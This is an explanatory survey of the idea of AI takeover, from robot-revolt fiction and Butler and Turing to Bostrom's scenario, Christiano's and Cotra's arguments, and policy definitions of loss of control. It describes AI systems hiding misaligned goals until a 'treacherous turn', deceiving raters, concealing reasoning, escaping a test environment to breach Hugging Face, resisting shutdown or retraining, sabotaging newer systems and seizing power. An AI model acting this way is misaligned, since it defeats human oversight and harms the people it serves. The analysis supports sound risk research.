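# AI takeover: where the term comes from, what it covers and how its probability is estimated

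## From robot revolts in fiction to an argument about real machines

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems govern the world instead of humans. People who use the phrase today usually mean systems that do not share human values. Some writers, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, count a world in which people hand over control, while others count only one in which AI systems seize it. Researchers and forecasters now estimate the probability of a takeover, but the idea is much older than their work and comes from stories about robots that turn on their makers.

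### Seizure and surrender in fiction

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. In the play, factory-built robots serve humans as slaves, grow more capable, revolt and kill most of humanity. In the process they lose the secret of making more robots, and their kind survives only because two of them become able to love and reproduce.

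The robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) take control of people's lives without revolting. They follow a Prime Directive to serve and obey, and to guard people from harm. Since almost any activity carries some risk of injury, they manoeuvre people into giving up one pursuit after another, and they use medicine to make the unhappy content. People cannot escape because the robots follow their instruction to the letter.

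D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) lies somewhere between the two. A government gives a supercomputer control of its defences to prevent war. The computer is more capable than its designers planned and concludes that it can best prevent war by ruling the world. When its makers secretly try to win back control, it watches them, kills enough people to force obedience, and offers humanity a choice between peace under its rule and death.

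*The Terminator* (1984) is the source of the picture that most readers will have in mind. Even in this series, the military first trusts the AI Skynet with its weapons. According to an older version of Wikipedia's *AI takeover* article, Skynet decides that all humans threaten its existence and sets out to exterminate them, first with nuclear weapons and later with hunter-killer machines and androids.

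Fiction already included both routes to machine rule, machines taking control and people giving it up, and often mixed them. Williamson and Jones are closer to the modern argument than the more famous film is, because their machines pursue a goal that humans gave them and that turns out to be badly chosen, rather than acting on a grudge.

### Butler and Turing

The argument that machines might really take over is older than any of these works. Samuel Butler, an Englishman then living in New Zealand, made it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a satirical letter that The Press of Christchurch printed on 13 June 1863 under the signature "Cellarius". He argued that machines evolve, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection, and that they change far faster than animals and plants do. People keep adding to machines' "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he thought would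 do for them what intellect has done for humans. He concluded that, in the course of ages, humans will find themselves the inferior race.

Butler expected the result to be rather comfortable. People would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live better under "the beneficent rule of the machines" than in their present wild state. Machines would have reason to treat humans well because they need humans to feed them, repair them and especially build new ones. But Butler recognized that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and machinery was already helping to make machinery. (Čapek's robots cannot make more of themselves after they kill the people who knew how.) Butler nevertheless called for war to the death against every machine, and added that if readers thought such a war impossible, their enslavement had already begun.

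In a preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that this letter was the first part of the 1872 novel he wrote. The novel develops it in *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise by a scholar in the imaginary country of Erewhon, where people give up machinery. The scholar fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which [machines] are becoming something very different", rather than any existing machine. He wants to check this development while people still can, and would destroy the most advanced machines of the day even though he admits that they are harmless. He also doubts that anyone could safely rely on a machine's moral sense. Elsewhere in the treatise, Butler again imagines humans surrendering to machines, with man as a parasite on them, an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid".

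In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, the mathematician Alan Turing considered what would follow if thinking machines were possible. The machines would not die, they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and they would soon surpass human abilities. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Turing did not explain why machines would want control or how they would get it, and the remark matters mostly because he was the one who made it.

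In his 1997 book *March of the Machines*, Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, called a machine takeover all but inevitable. His reasons were that economic incentives favour automation, that arms races push robotic weapons towards greater autonomy, and that machines modifying themselves towards a "will to survive" are more likely to resist shutdown.

### A change of label

Wikipedia covered the stories and the predictions in one article, first titled "Cybernetic revolt" and later renamed "AI takeover". The old title fitted badly, and in 2006 editors disputed whether peaceful machine rule, like that of Williamson's robots, belonged with revolt, like that of Čapek's.

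Two blog posts appear to copy the article's earlier wording. *Cybernetic Revolt* (2007) describes a science fiction scenario, also known as "the computers take over", in which AIs decide that humans are a threat and try to destroy or enslave them. In The Daily Omnivore's *Cybernetic Revolt* (2011), the machines may instead decide that humans are inferior or are oppressors. Both definitions require a hostile decision, so neither covers "With Folded Hands". The second post dates from October 2011, which suggests that the article was renamed after that. The version of *AI takeover* that summarises the Skynet plot still refers to "the cybernetic revolt" of the Matrix films.

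Under its new name, the article covers everything from gradual economic dominance by machines to a sudden uprising. The renaming widened the subject but didn't settle what the term meant, and in 2017 an editor complained that no reliable source defined it. Researchers had been using the words, though. In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson wrote of a project that bursts ahead of the others and could "take over the world", in an exchange that later appeared as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "An AI takeover scenario" as a heading in a 2014 book, but a scenario describes one way a takeover could happen and leaves open what else should count as one.

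### The indifferent optimiser

A new account of the machine's motive changed the subject more than the new label did. Its best-known early statement is a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his draft of the chapter dates from August 2006.

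He starts with how a capable program works. A programmer who wants to write a chess program that can beat them cannot specify its moves, because it would then play no better than they do. Instead, the programmer defines winning and has the program search for moves that lead to it. The programmer still chooses the goal but can no longer predict the moves, and choosing the right goal matters more as the search gets stronger.

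Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of failure. In a philosophical failure, the programmer builds what he meant to build, but it was a bad idea; Yudkowsky's example is someone who programs in communism. In a technical failure, the system does not do what its programmer thinks it does. He illustrated this with a proposal to give intelligent machines emotions instead of laws, starting with love for people, which they would learn from signs of human happiness such as smiles. He objected that a system trained on pictures of smiling people might just as well have learned to value tiny molecular smiley faces. Either goal would fit the training examples, and the difference would show only once the system had the power to fill the world with whatever it valued.

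The usual word for this now is misalignment. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers meant it to have. It may pursue the wrong goal with great skill, so it need not be faulty in the ordinary sense, and it need not be hostile. In a line people still quote, Yudkowsky wrote that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that human bodies consist of atoms it could use for something else.

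He also dropped the robot armies. An AI with molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, would not need them, nor would it need blackmail or economic pressure. Once it had fast infrastructure of its own, events would run on its timescale instead of a human one. This is the most speculative part of the chapter. The argument from indifference does not depend on nanotechnology in particular, but it does require some way for an AI to manage without people. Butler expected machines to treat humans well because they would depend on humans, and that reason does not apply to an AI that can manage without them.

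The argument rests on two general claims. Yudkowsky later summarized them in a list and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which he denied, and Caplan (2016) published the list with his replies. One of the claims, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence can serve more or less any goal, so a very capable AI would not become kind merely by being capable. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to judge.

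The other claim, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals intact, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. The usual example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It will make fewer if somebody switches it off and more if it controls more matter and energy, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown and gain resources even though it doesn't value power for itself. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the same point about a system whose only goal is to play chess. Researchers use the term power-seeking for gaining resources, influence or freedom from shutdown because these help with almost any goal.

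Instrumental convergence is a claim about what would be useful to an agent that consistently pursues a goal. It does not show that the systems people build will be such agents, and critics argue that the whole idea projects human motives onto machines.

### Bostrom's scenario

Bostrom combined these ideas in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Academics outside the small circle around Yudkowsky also took up the book, and Brundage reviewed it in the journal *Futures* (*Taking superintelligence seriously*, 2015).

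The argument about real machines draws on a 1965 proposal by the mathematician I. J. Good. As Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion.

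Bostrom added two terms for what might come next. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let one actor dominate the world. An actor with such a lead may or may not exploit it. If it does, one possible result is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A democratic world government would count as a singleton, so the term does not imply an AI or a tyranny.

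Bostrom argues that whether a front-runner gets a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. If this takes a few days, a rival six months behind has no chance to respond. If it takes decades, several projects will probably be going through the transition at the same time, and none may ever be far enough ahead. In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that such a burst by a single project is unlikely, because useful advances spread from one project to the next.

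The takeover scenario itself has four phases.

1. Pre-criticality. Researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence. At first it relies on them for most of the work, and it does more of the work itself as it grows more capable.
2. Recursive self-improvement. The AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. Its improvements speed up further improvements, and the resulting intelligence explosion gives it other abilities that it lacked, including strategy, persuasion, hacking and technological research.
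3. Covert preparation. The AI works out a plan for its long-term goals. If those goals conflict with human wishes, it hides the conflict and acts cooperative while it is still weak enough to stop. It may talk its keepers into giving it internet access, or break out by hacking, and then collect money, computing power and helpers.
4. Overt implementation. The AI is now strong enough that secrecy no longer serves a purpose. It may strike directly at humans and at any automated systems that could resist it. Humans may also die as a side effect, when it covers the planet with factories and power plants and destroys their habitat.

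Bostrom also allows for a quieter last phase, in which the AI hijacks political processes, manipulates financial markets and biases the flow of information. He meant the details as illustration, since a superintelligence could presumably find a better plan than any he could think of. The argument depends less on these details than on one system getting very far ahead, so it gives a reader who doubts the second phase no reason to accept the fourth.

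The third phase would be hard to detect by testing, because a misaligned AI that is biding its time would behave as well as a well-meaning one. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a strong one will behave. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when the misaligned AI stops pretending.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

A takeover need not mean extinction, although everyone dies in the most dramatic version of Bostrom's fourth phase. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Bostrom's own definition refers instead to the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. An AI that replaced humanity would also be intelligent and come from Earth, so minds would still exist. For Bostrom, the catastrophe in that case would be the loss of what the future could have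 held.

Older stories illustrate the differences between AI takeover, human extinction and existential catastrophe. "With Folded Hands" ends with the population alive, cared for and permanently unable to decide anything, which is an existential catastrophe without extinction. In *The Terminator*, billions die but a human resistance fights on. If it wins and civilisation recovers, there has been neither extinction nor existential catastrophe. Isaac Asimov wrote several stories about Multivac, a computer that comes to hold world power, rules kindly and arouses no resentment. Many people would hesitate to call that a catastrophe, which is one reason definitions of AI takeover tend to include a condition about values. An engineered pandemic could kill everyone without an AI takeover.

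Human extinction cannot be more probable than existential catastrophe, because every extinction is an existential catastrophe. The probability of AI takeover, however, can be higher or lower than the probability of extinction. Someone who gives a 20% chance of AI takeover and a 10% chance of human extinction from all causes is not contradicting themselves, because they may think that many takeovers would leave people alive.

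## Deciding what counts as a takeover

Two people can expect the same future and still give different probabilities of AI takeover, because they count different outcomes. Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. Who ends up in control: AI systems, a group of people using AI, or nobody?
2. Did they seize control, or did people hand it over?
3. Do their values match ours?
4. Can people reverse the outcome?
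5. Does anyone have to die?

### Christiano's definition

In 2023 Christiano, whose 22% estimate is among the best known, defined an AI takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and we failed to build ones that share our values or care much about helping us. The definition covers both AI systems seizing power and people giving it to them a little at a time. It doesn't require anyone to die, and Christiano allows that the resulting future might not be terrible by some objective standard, though he expects it to be pretty bad on average.

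If Asimov's Multivac really shares human values or cares a lot about people, the condition about values means that its rule is not a takeover in Christiano's sense. Someone who asks only whether humans are still in charge would count it as one. Christiano thinks that AI systems might take over and still care a little about humans, perhaps enough to leave many of them alive. He would call that a takeover, but his definition gives no threshold for how much AI systems must care about humans before their rule stops counting as one.

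He also includes takeovers by AI systems that earlier AI systems built. Humans could keep control of the first powerful systems and still lose control to later ones.

The definition does not settle whether a temporary takeover counts. If the human resistance in *The Terminator* eventually beat Skynet, a historian would probably call the episode a takeover that failed in the end. A forecaster who cares about humanity's long-term future might not count it, and should say so before giving a probability.

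### Going out with a whimper or a bang

Christiano had already described two ways AI could go wrong in *What failure looks like* (2019). He meant them to replace the stock image of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. Both assume that developers have failed to make AI systems that try to do what people want.

The story he calls "going out with a whimper" begins with machine learning, which improves a program by trial and error and works best on goals that people can measure easily and soon. It is easier to persuade a voter than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As companies and governments rely more on such systems, the measures stop reflecting what people cared about. Police systems suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. Investors own profitable companies on paper, while their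 advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has had an effect on the world.

For a while people notice these problems and improve the measures. Eventually improving the measures becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people use more trial and error for that too, again with some easily measured goal. People do get richer for a time, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the end they can no longer influence where society is going.

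This fits Christiano's later definition reasonably well, even though nobody seized anything and no AI system had to want power. It is unclear whether AI systems "govern" such a world, because shareholders still own their shares, ministers still hold office, and there may be no machine giving orders. The values condition is also open to argument, and Christiano expects people living through it to disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

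The other story, "going out with a bang", is about systems that seek influence. Training tests many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well whenever performing well is the best way to gain influence, so developers may select such systems by accident. Because people give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, the best strategy for an influence-seeking system is to seem trustworthy. Such systems provide useful services and sensible advice until society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. Then, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, they stop behaving as intended. Christiano also gives a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and the automated forces ignore it.

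People who reserve the word "takeover" for seizures would include the bang and probably exclude the whimper. But the two stories overlap, because if influence-seeking systems are present in the whimper world, they can push it quickly into the bang. A reader objected in the comments that Christiano's wording made people think no robot armies would be involved. Christiano agreed that robot armies are an important part of the bang, and that a robot takeover would follow the whimper too, perhaps within about a year. He had concentrated on the slow part because he thought it was the last time when people could still do something. On this view, people first give up some control and AI systems then seize the rest, so a strict definition and a loose one may count many of the same futures.

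The comments also describe a case that is hard to classify under any definition. AI systems with robot armies take over the United States and China, while Japan's AI systems and robot army stay under human control, and both the AI-run and human-run countries last. Whether this counts as *the* AI takeover or as two local ones depends on how much of the world AI systems must govern to meet the definition.

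### Disempowerment and coups

"Takeover" emphasizes who gains power, while "disempowerment", the term the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), refers to what humans lose. He considers AI systems that can plan and that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. In his argument, such systems seek power in ways nobody intended and collectively disempower more or less all of humanity, permanently, even if no single system dominates the others.

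Carlsmith treats whether this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as a separate step with its own probability. This separation is useful because a person might agree that humans are likely to lose power to AI and still think that the future would go well. Christiano's definition of "takeover" does not allow for that view because it includes a bad match of values.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could suffer the same loss without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, the pressure to serve them weakens. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies and its security from automated forces has less reason to listen to voters.

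The process resembles Christiano's whimper, but it can have a different cause. His story begins with a failure to build systems that do what people want. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system did what its user asked, because each company and government would still have a reason to replace people before its competitors did. It is unclear whether Christiano's definition covers that case, because the AI systems may care about their users and it is hard to say that any human or machine governs the whole.

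A co-author of the paper has replied that gradual disempowerment also raises the risk of a takeover. This seems right, because AI systems that already ran factories, ministries and the army would have much less left to seize, and the people who might have stopped them would have lost most of their power to do so. Forecasters should therefore not treat the two probabilities as independent.

In an AI-enabled coup, humans end up in control. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought described the risk in 2025. A person who wants to seize a country has always needed many others to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials could remove that check. Davidson and colleagues worry about leaders who deploy AI systems loyal to them alone, developers who build in secret loyalties, and a small group with sole access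 to the most capable systems. The AI may be working exactly as its controllers intend, so solving misalignment would not prevent such a coup and might make it easier.

Most definitions of AI takeover exclude cases where humans use AI to seize power, but the word "takeover" is sometimes used for these too. In the constitution it published in 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic counts a global takeover among the most catastrophic outcomes, whether by AI systems or by a group of humans, including Anthropic employees, using AI to seize power illegitimately. Some cases are mixed. A dictator whose army consists of AI systems is in control only as long as they obey, and if they are misaligned, he could end up in the position of Christiano's military leaders.

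80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, lists power-seeking AI, extreme power concentration and gradual disempowerment as three separate problems. The division makes sense for someone choosing what to work on, since preventing a coup and preventing misalignment require different measures. It is less useful for adding up probabilities, because all three could happen in the same future.

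### "Loss of control" in policy

Policy documents more often use "loss of control". One widely used definition comes from a series of reports that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) changes the last condition, so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible".

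The new wording makes it explicit that people might regain control but suffer terrible losses in doing so. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its incident response plans on whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". It adds that the impossible cases could leave humanity permanently marginalised rather than extinct.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so much for decisions and other important functions that they no longer have control. This is close to the distinction between seizing power and being given it. Their section on loss of control deals only with the active form, though they discuss some scenarios similar to the passive form under risks to human autonomy. The section therefore leaves out most of the "whimper"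 scenario, which AI takeover in Christiano's sense includes. But it covers cases he might exclude, such as a person deliberately instructing an AI system to undermine human control.

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, sets a much lower bar. It covers people no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss can involve a single model, and it need not be lasting or hard to reverse. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly broad definition, under which developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. An erratic system that does not seek power could meet this definition, although the study covers only systems that do.

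Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to put some order into this in their *Loss of Control Playbook*. They compared scenarios by severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. They ended up with three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
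- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as when humanity becomes extinct.

The boundaries are deliberately rough. Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from the literature on a graph, using economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. They based the line between deviation and bounded loss of control on the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national. They left out human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature, which is a large omission for anyone interested in takeover. Their scale runs from economic damage to extinction, so it has no obvious place for the world of "With Folded Hands".

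Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found that some researchers picture loss of control as a sudden breakout from a laboratory, while others picture a slow build-up over years. Researchers also disagree about whether losing control is itself a harm or only a dangerous condition that may lead to one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither the EU Code nor California's SB 53, which requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks, defines loss of control completely enough for consistent oversight.

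In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that writers on the subject rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set and reliably achieve attainable goals whose outcome is not already certain. Power over the things around us is not enough, since a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. People can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it, for example if AI disrupted the food supply so badly that they could not get what they want.

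This separates losing control of a machine from losing control of our own future, which the policy term tends to treat as one, but the resulting concept is very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that, on their definition, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time and does not require anything close to superintelligence. Their definition is better for explaining how a loss might happen than for identifying which losses would amount to a takeover.

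The broad policy term still has advantages for regulators. Inspectors can check whether a company is able to shut down a particular model, and they do not need to settle whether AI will someday rule the world. They can also act on small failures before a large one occurs. But a probability of "loss of control" means little unless the reader knows which outcome it covers. A 20% chance might refer to one company losing control of a model for a few hours or to the end of human self-government.

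The table compares the main terms on the five questions.

| Term | Who ends up in control? | Seized or handed over? | Must the AI's values differ from ours? | Can people reverse it? | Must anyone die? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, in Christiano's sense | AI systems | Either | Yes, and it must not care much about helping us | Left open | No |
| Disempowerment, in Carlsmith's argument | AI systems, perhaps many | Seized | Yes, at least in seeking power nobody intended | No | No |
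| Gradual disempowerment | AI systems or nobody | Mostly handed over | No | Perhaps not | No |
| AI-enabled coup | A person or small group | Seized | No, the AI obeys the group | Left open | No |
| Active loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it | Nobody controls the AI systems | AI systems undermine control | No, someone may have directed them | At extreme cost or not at all | No |
| Loss of control in the EU Code | Left open | Either | No | Possibly with ease | No |
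| Strict loss of control, as Stix and colleagues define it | Left open | Either | No | No | Extinction is the main example |

### The Hugging Face breach

A 2026 incident shows how much these terms differ. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Under the broad definitions, there is a good case for calling this a loss of control. OpenAI had failed to keep its agents within the limits it had set, which suggests that it could not reliably direct them, in the EU Code's terms, or reliably predict and steer them, in Uuk and colleagues' terms. The breach fits even more clearly under a US Senate bill quoted by Stix and colleagues, which includes an AI system operating beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. On Stix and colleagues' own scale,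 the breach would probably be a deviation.

It does not meet the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, because regaining control did not require extreme sacrifice. Nor was it a takeover in any of the senses above. The agents got into another company's computers without permission, but they did not come to govern a country or the world, and humanity could still decide what to do about them.

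## Checking the argument that takeover is likely by default

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were a long way from governing anything. The case for expecting a takeover concerns much more capable systems, and it has five links:

1. People will build AI systems with long-term goals.
2. Those goals will be misaligned.
3. The systems will seek power.
4. They will get it.
5. Humans will lose theirs.

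80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a 2025 profile by Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi, covers all five but divides the argument differently. It claims that people will probably build advanced AI with long-term goals, that such systems may be inclined to seek power and disempower humanity, that they could succeed and cause an existential catastrophe, that people might build them without enough safeguards despite the risk, and that work on the problem is neglected and can make progress. The last claim is a reason to work in the field and has no bearing on how likely a takeover is. The profile mainly uses the term "power-seeking" rather than "takeover".

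Most of these claims are qualified with "may" or "could", and 80,000 Hours calls the argument strong but not decisive. Ajeya Cotra and her manager Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, went further in 2022 and argued that a takeover is likely unless people take specific steps to prevent it.

### Long-term goals

Karnofsky (2022), in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, uses the word "aim" because talk of an AI system's goals can suggest that it has desires. The chess computer Deep Blue aims for checkmate in the sense that it picks moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate. An assistant told to buy a great television at a great price could plan in the same way without wanting a television, using emails, payments and computer code as its moves.

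80,000 Hours expects companies to build systems with longer-term goals because longer tasks are worth more money. The testing organisation METR found that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months. To do a month's work, a system has to represent the intended result, split the work into steps and revise its plan as it goes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this link in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI systems to remain useful tools that humans control, not to become agents that pursue goals on their own. 80,000 Hours replies that keeping a human involved may eventually make the results worse. This has already happened in chess, and in a trial of medical diagnosis, a language model alone did better than doctors using it. Companies would then have a reason to hand whole jobs over to AI, including the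 choice of goals.

The reply is convincing about incentives, but the diagnosis trial adds little to it. A program that diagnoses well without a doctor is still a tool, with no goal beyond the current case. An AI chief executive instructed to raise profits over several years would be a better example.

The scope of a system's goal also matters. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) contrasts two share-trading systems. The first system's goal is to give advice on a particular trade within the next minute. The second's is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. Bales calls the second goal "broadly scoped", and goals like this make great power worth having.

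### Learning to manage the raters

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (July 2022) gives the most detailed argument that training will produce misaligned systems. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text and video, then to imitate what people do on a computer. Finally, it tries a wide range of difficult tasks, people or automatic checks score the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

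Cotra makes three assumptions:

- Magma races to train the most powerful model it can and does not stop short of one that could defeat humanity.
- Training of this kind, on a large enough scale, will produce such a model.
- Magma works hard on everyday safety, such as preventing prejudiced remarks and the accidental deletion of a customer's code, but takes only the most obvious steps against a takeover.

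The problem arises because raters make mistakes. In a simple example from Karnofsky, a rater with a false belief asks a model about it, then marks the true answer as bad and the false one as good. The model could be learning to answer honestly or to give whatever answer the rater will think is correct. Both rules score equally well when the rater is right, but the second scores better when the rater is wrong, so in the long run training favours it.

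To follow that rule well, a model has to understand its raters. Cotra expects Alex to do so, partly because Magma wants it to be good at machine-learning research and at helping people. She calls this understanding situational awareness, and compares Alex to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking. Alex then does what she calls "playing the training game", making its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma and knowingly going against Magma's intentions whenever that scores better. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by lying about whether the Earth goes round the Sun.

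The obvious fixes still reward Alex for playing the training game. If Magma hires more thoughtful raters, Alex does best by finding out what those raters overlook. If Magma sets up situations in which lying seems to earn reward and then punishes Alex for lying, Alex does best by working out which situations are traps. Honesty could at best score as well as playing the training game, and only if Alex never met a case in training where it could see that deception would earn more reward. 80,000 Hours describes something similar in real models, where OpenAI researchers found that penalising a model for thinking about misbehaviour in its written reasoning can teach it to hide those thoughts and misbehave anyway.

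The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that humans create AI systems and can design them not to cause large-scale harm. Companies also have a commercial reason to do so. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini find this reasonable in principle but doubt that it will be easy. Designers can reward the wrong result by accident. One program, rewarded for earning points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles to collect them instead of winning the race. Customers would notice a fault like that and the company would fix it, but customers would be much less likely to notice a fault that the system was hiding.

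Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answer Cotra more directly. They point out that secretly plotting murder does not improve a model's performance on its training tasks. Since planning uses computing power, training may leave models with only the goals that earn rewards, and those may be the goals people want. Cotra considers a related suggestion, that honesty is a simple strategy which training will tend to find. She thinks relying on this is dangerous, because a training method powerful enough to produce Alex would have to be weak in exactly the way that suits us. That is a good reason for caution, but her argument shows only that honesty would not be the highest-scoring strategy in her scenario. Only experiments can show how reliably training finds the highest-scoring one.

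Cotra allows that Alex might still come to care about people, but says that a benevolent Alex would have had to play the training game as skilfully as any other version to keep its scores up. Magma therefore could not tell from Alex's behaviour whether it was benevolent.

### From pleasing people to seeking power

Cotra does not think that Alex managing the people who judge it would alone be an existential threat, as students and salespeople do the same. The danger comes when Magma puts Alex to work, perhaps as hundreds of thousands or millions of copies. These copies speed up research, including work on better computers and better versions of Alex. Before long, Magma's staff understand events in their data centre about as well as someone from 1700 would understand a speeded-up film of the next three centuries. The staff can see whether profits are rising, but they can no longer judge most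 individual decisions.

Cotra argues that at that point Alex has a reason to seize control, whatever it learned to pursue in training. If it pursues reward, it can get the maximum indefinitely by taking over the computers that record the reward and defending them. If it has picked up other goals, it can pursue them better without people who might retrain it or switch it off. Catching an early attempt might not help, because Magma would probably punish Alex, which could teach it to wait until it was sure to win.

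Pinker and the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yann LeCun think that people with such fears are projecting human psychology onto machines. They argue that the drive to dominate is a product of evolution, and that an intelligent machine need not have it. Karnofsky also does not expect AI systems to have such a drive or to resent humans, but he replies that power is useful for almost any aim, which is the claim of instrumental convergence. For example, an AI assistant might deceive a seller, without malice, to get a cheaper television.

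This answers the objection about drives. A better objection, which Bales and colleagues explain, is that power might not help with the goals that AI systems actually end up with. Training and human intentions will probably limit those goals, so power could be useful for most conceivable goals without being useful for the ones AI systems have. Some of the intermediate steps are also open to doubt. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor.

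One objection is that very intelligent people don't usually try to take over the world. 80,000 Hours answers that most people are fairly evenly matched and gain a lot by cooperating, while AI systems might be far more capable than humans and need nothing from them. Some people expect AI systems to have moral scruples because nearly all humans do. Cotra replies that humans under the almost total control of a group with different values would not have to be psychopaths to rebel.

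### A conditional conclusion

Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if all three of her assumptions hold. She finds the assumption about training plausible, but she doesn't claim that the other two are true. She makes those two to set aside arguments about how people would react to warning signs, and she considers her story very unlikely in its exact form. Quoting her conclusion as a forecast leaves out the condition in her paper's title.

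The condition matters because researchers are working on some of the methods Cotra left out of her scenario. They include inspecting a model's internal workings and having AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge which is telling the truth. Cotra thought such methods could be safer but saw no strong evidence that people could supervise very capable systems reliably. She also worried that a race between companies would make her assumption about safety true in practice, because the least cautious would get ahead.

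### Hundreds of millions of copies

A system that seeks power might not be able to get it. Bostrom's scenario relied on one superintelligent system getting far ahead of everyone else. In 2022 Karnofsky argued that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

His calculation starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He supposed that around 2036 somebody trains the first system able to do almost any intellectual work a person can do remotely. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, he calculated that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than a thousand times the number of people who work at Google. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware, and could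 find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

80,000 Hours builds its main example of a takeover on a workforce of this size, though it calls the number fairly aggressive and says that companies might start with thousands or millions of copies. In this example, a company copies a system that has concealed its power-seeking goals, so all the copies share them. The copies do valuable work, come to outnumber human workers and control enormous resources. Progress in robotics lets them act in the physical world too. Many people decide that the risks were exaggerated. As in Bostrom's scenario, the systems prepare in secret, perhaps also sabotaging newer AI systems, until they have an overwhelming advantage such as new weapons or control of the world's computer networks.

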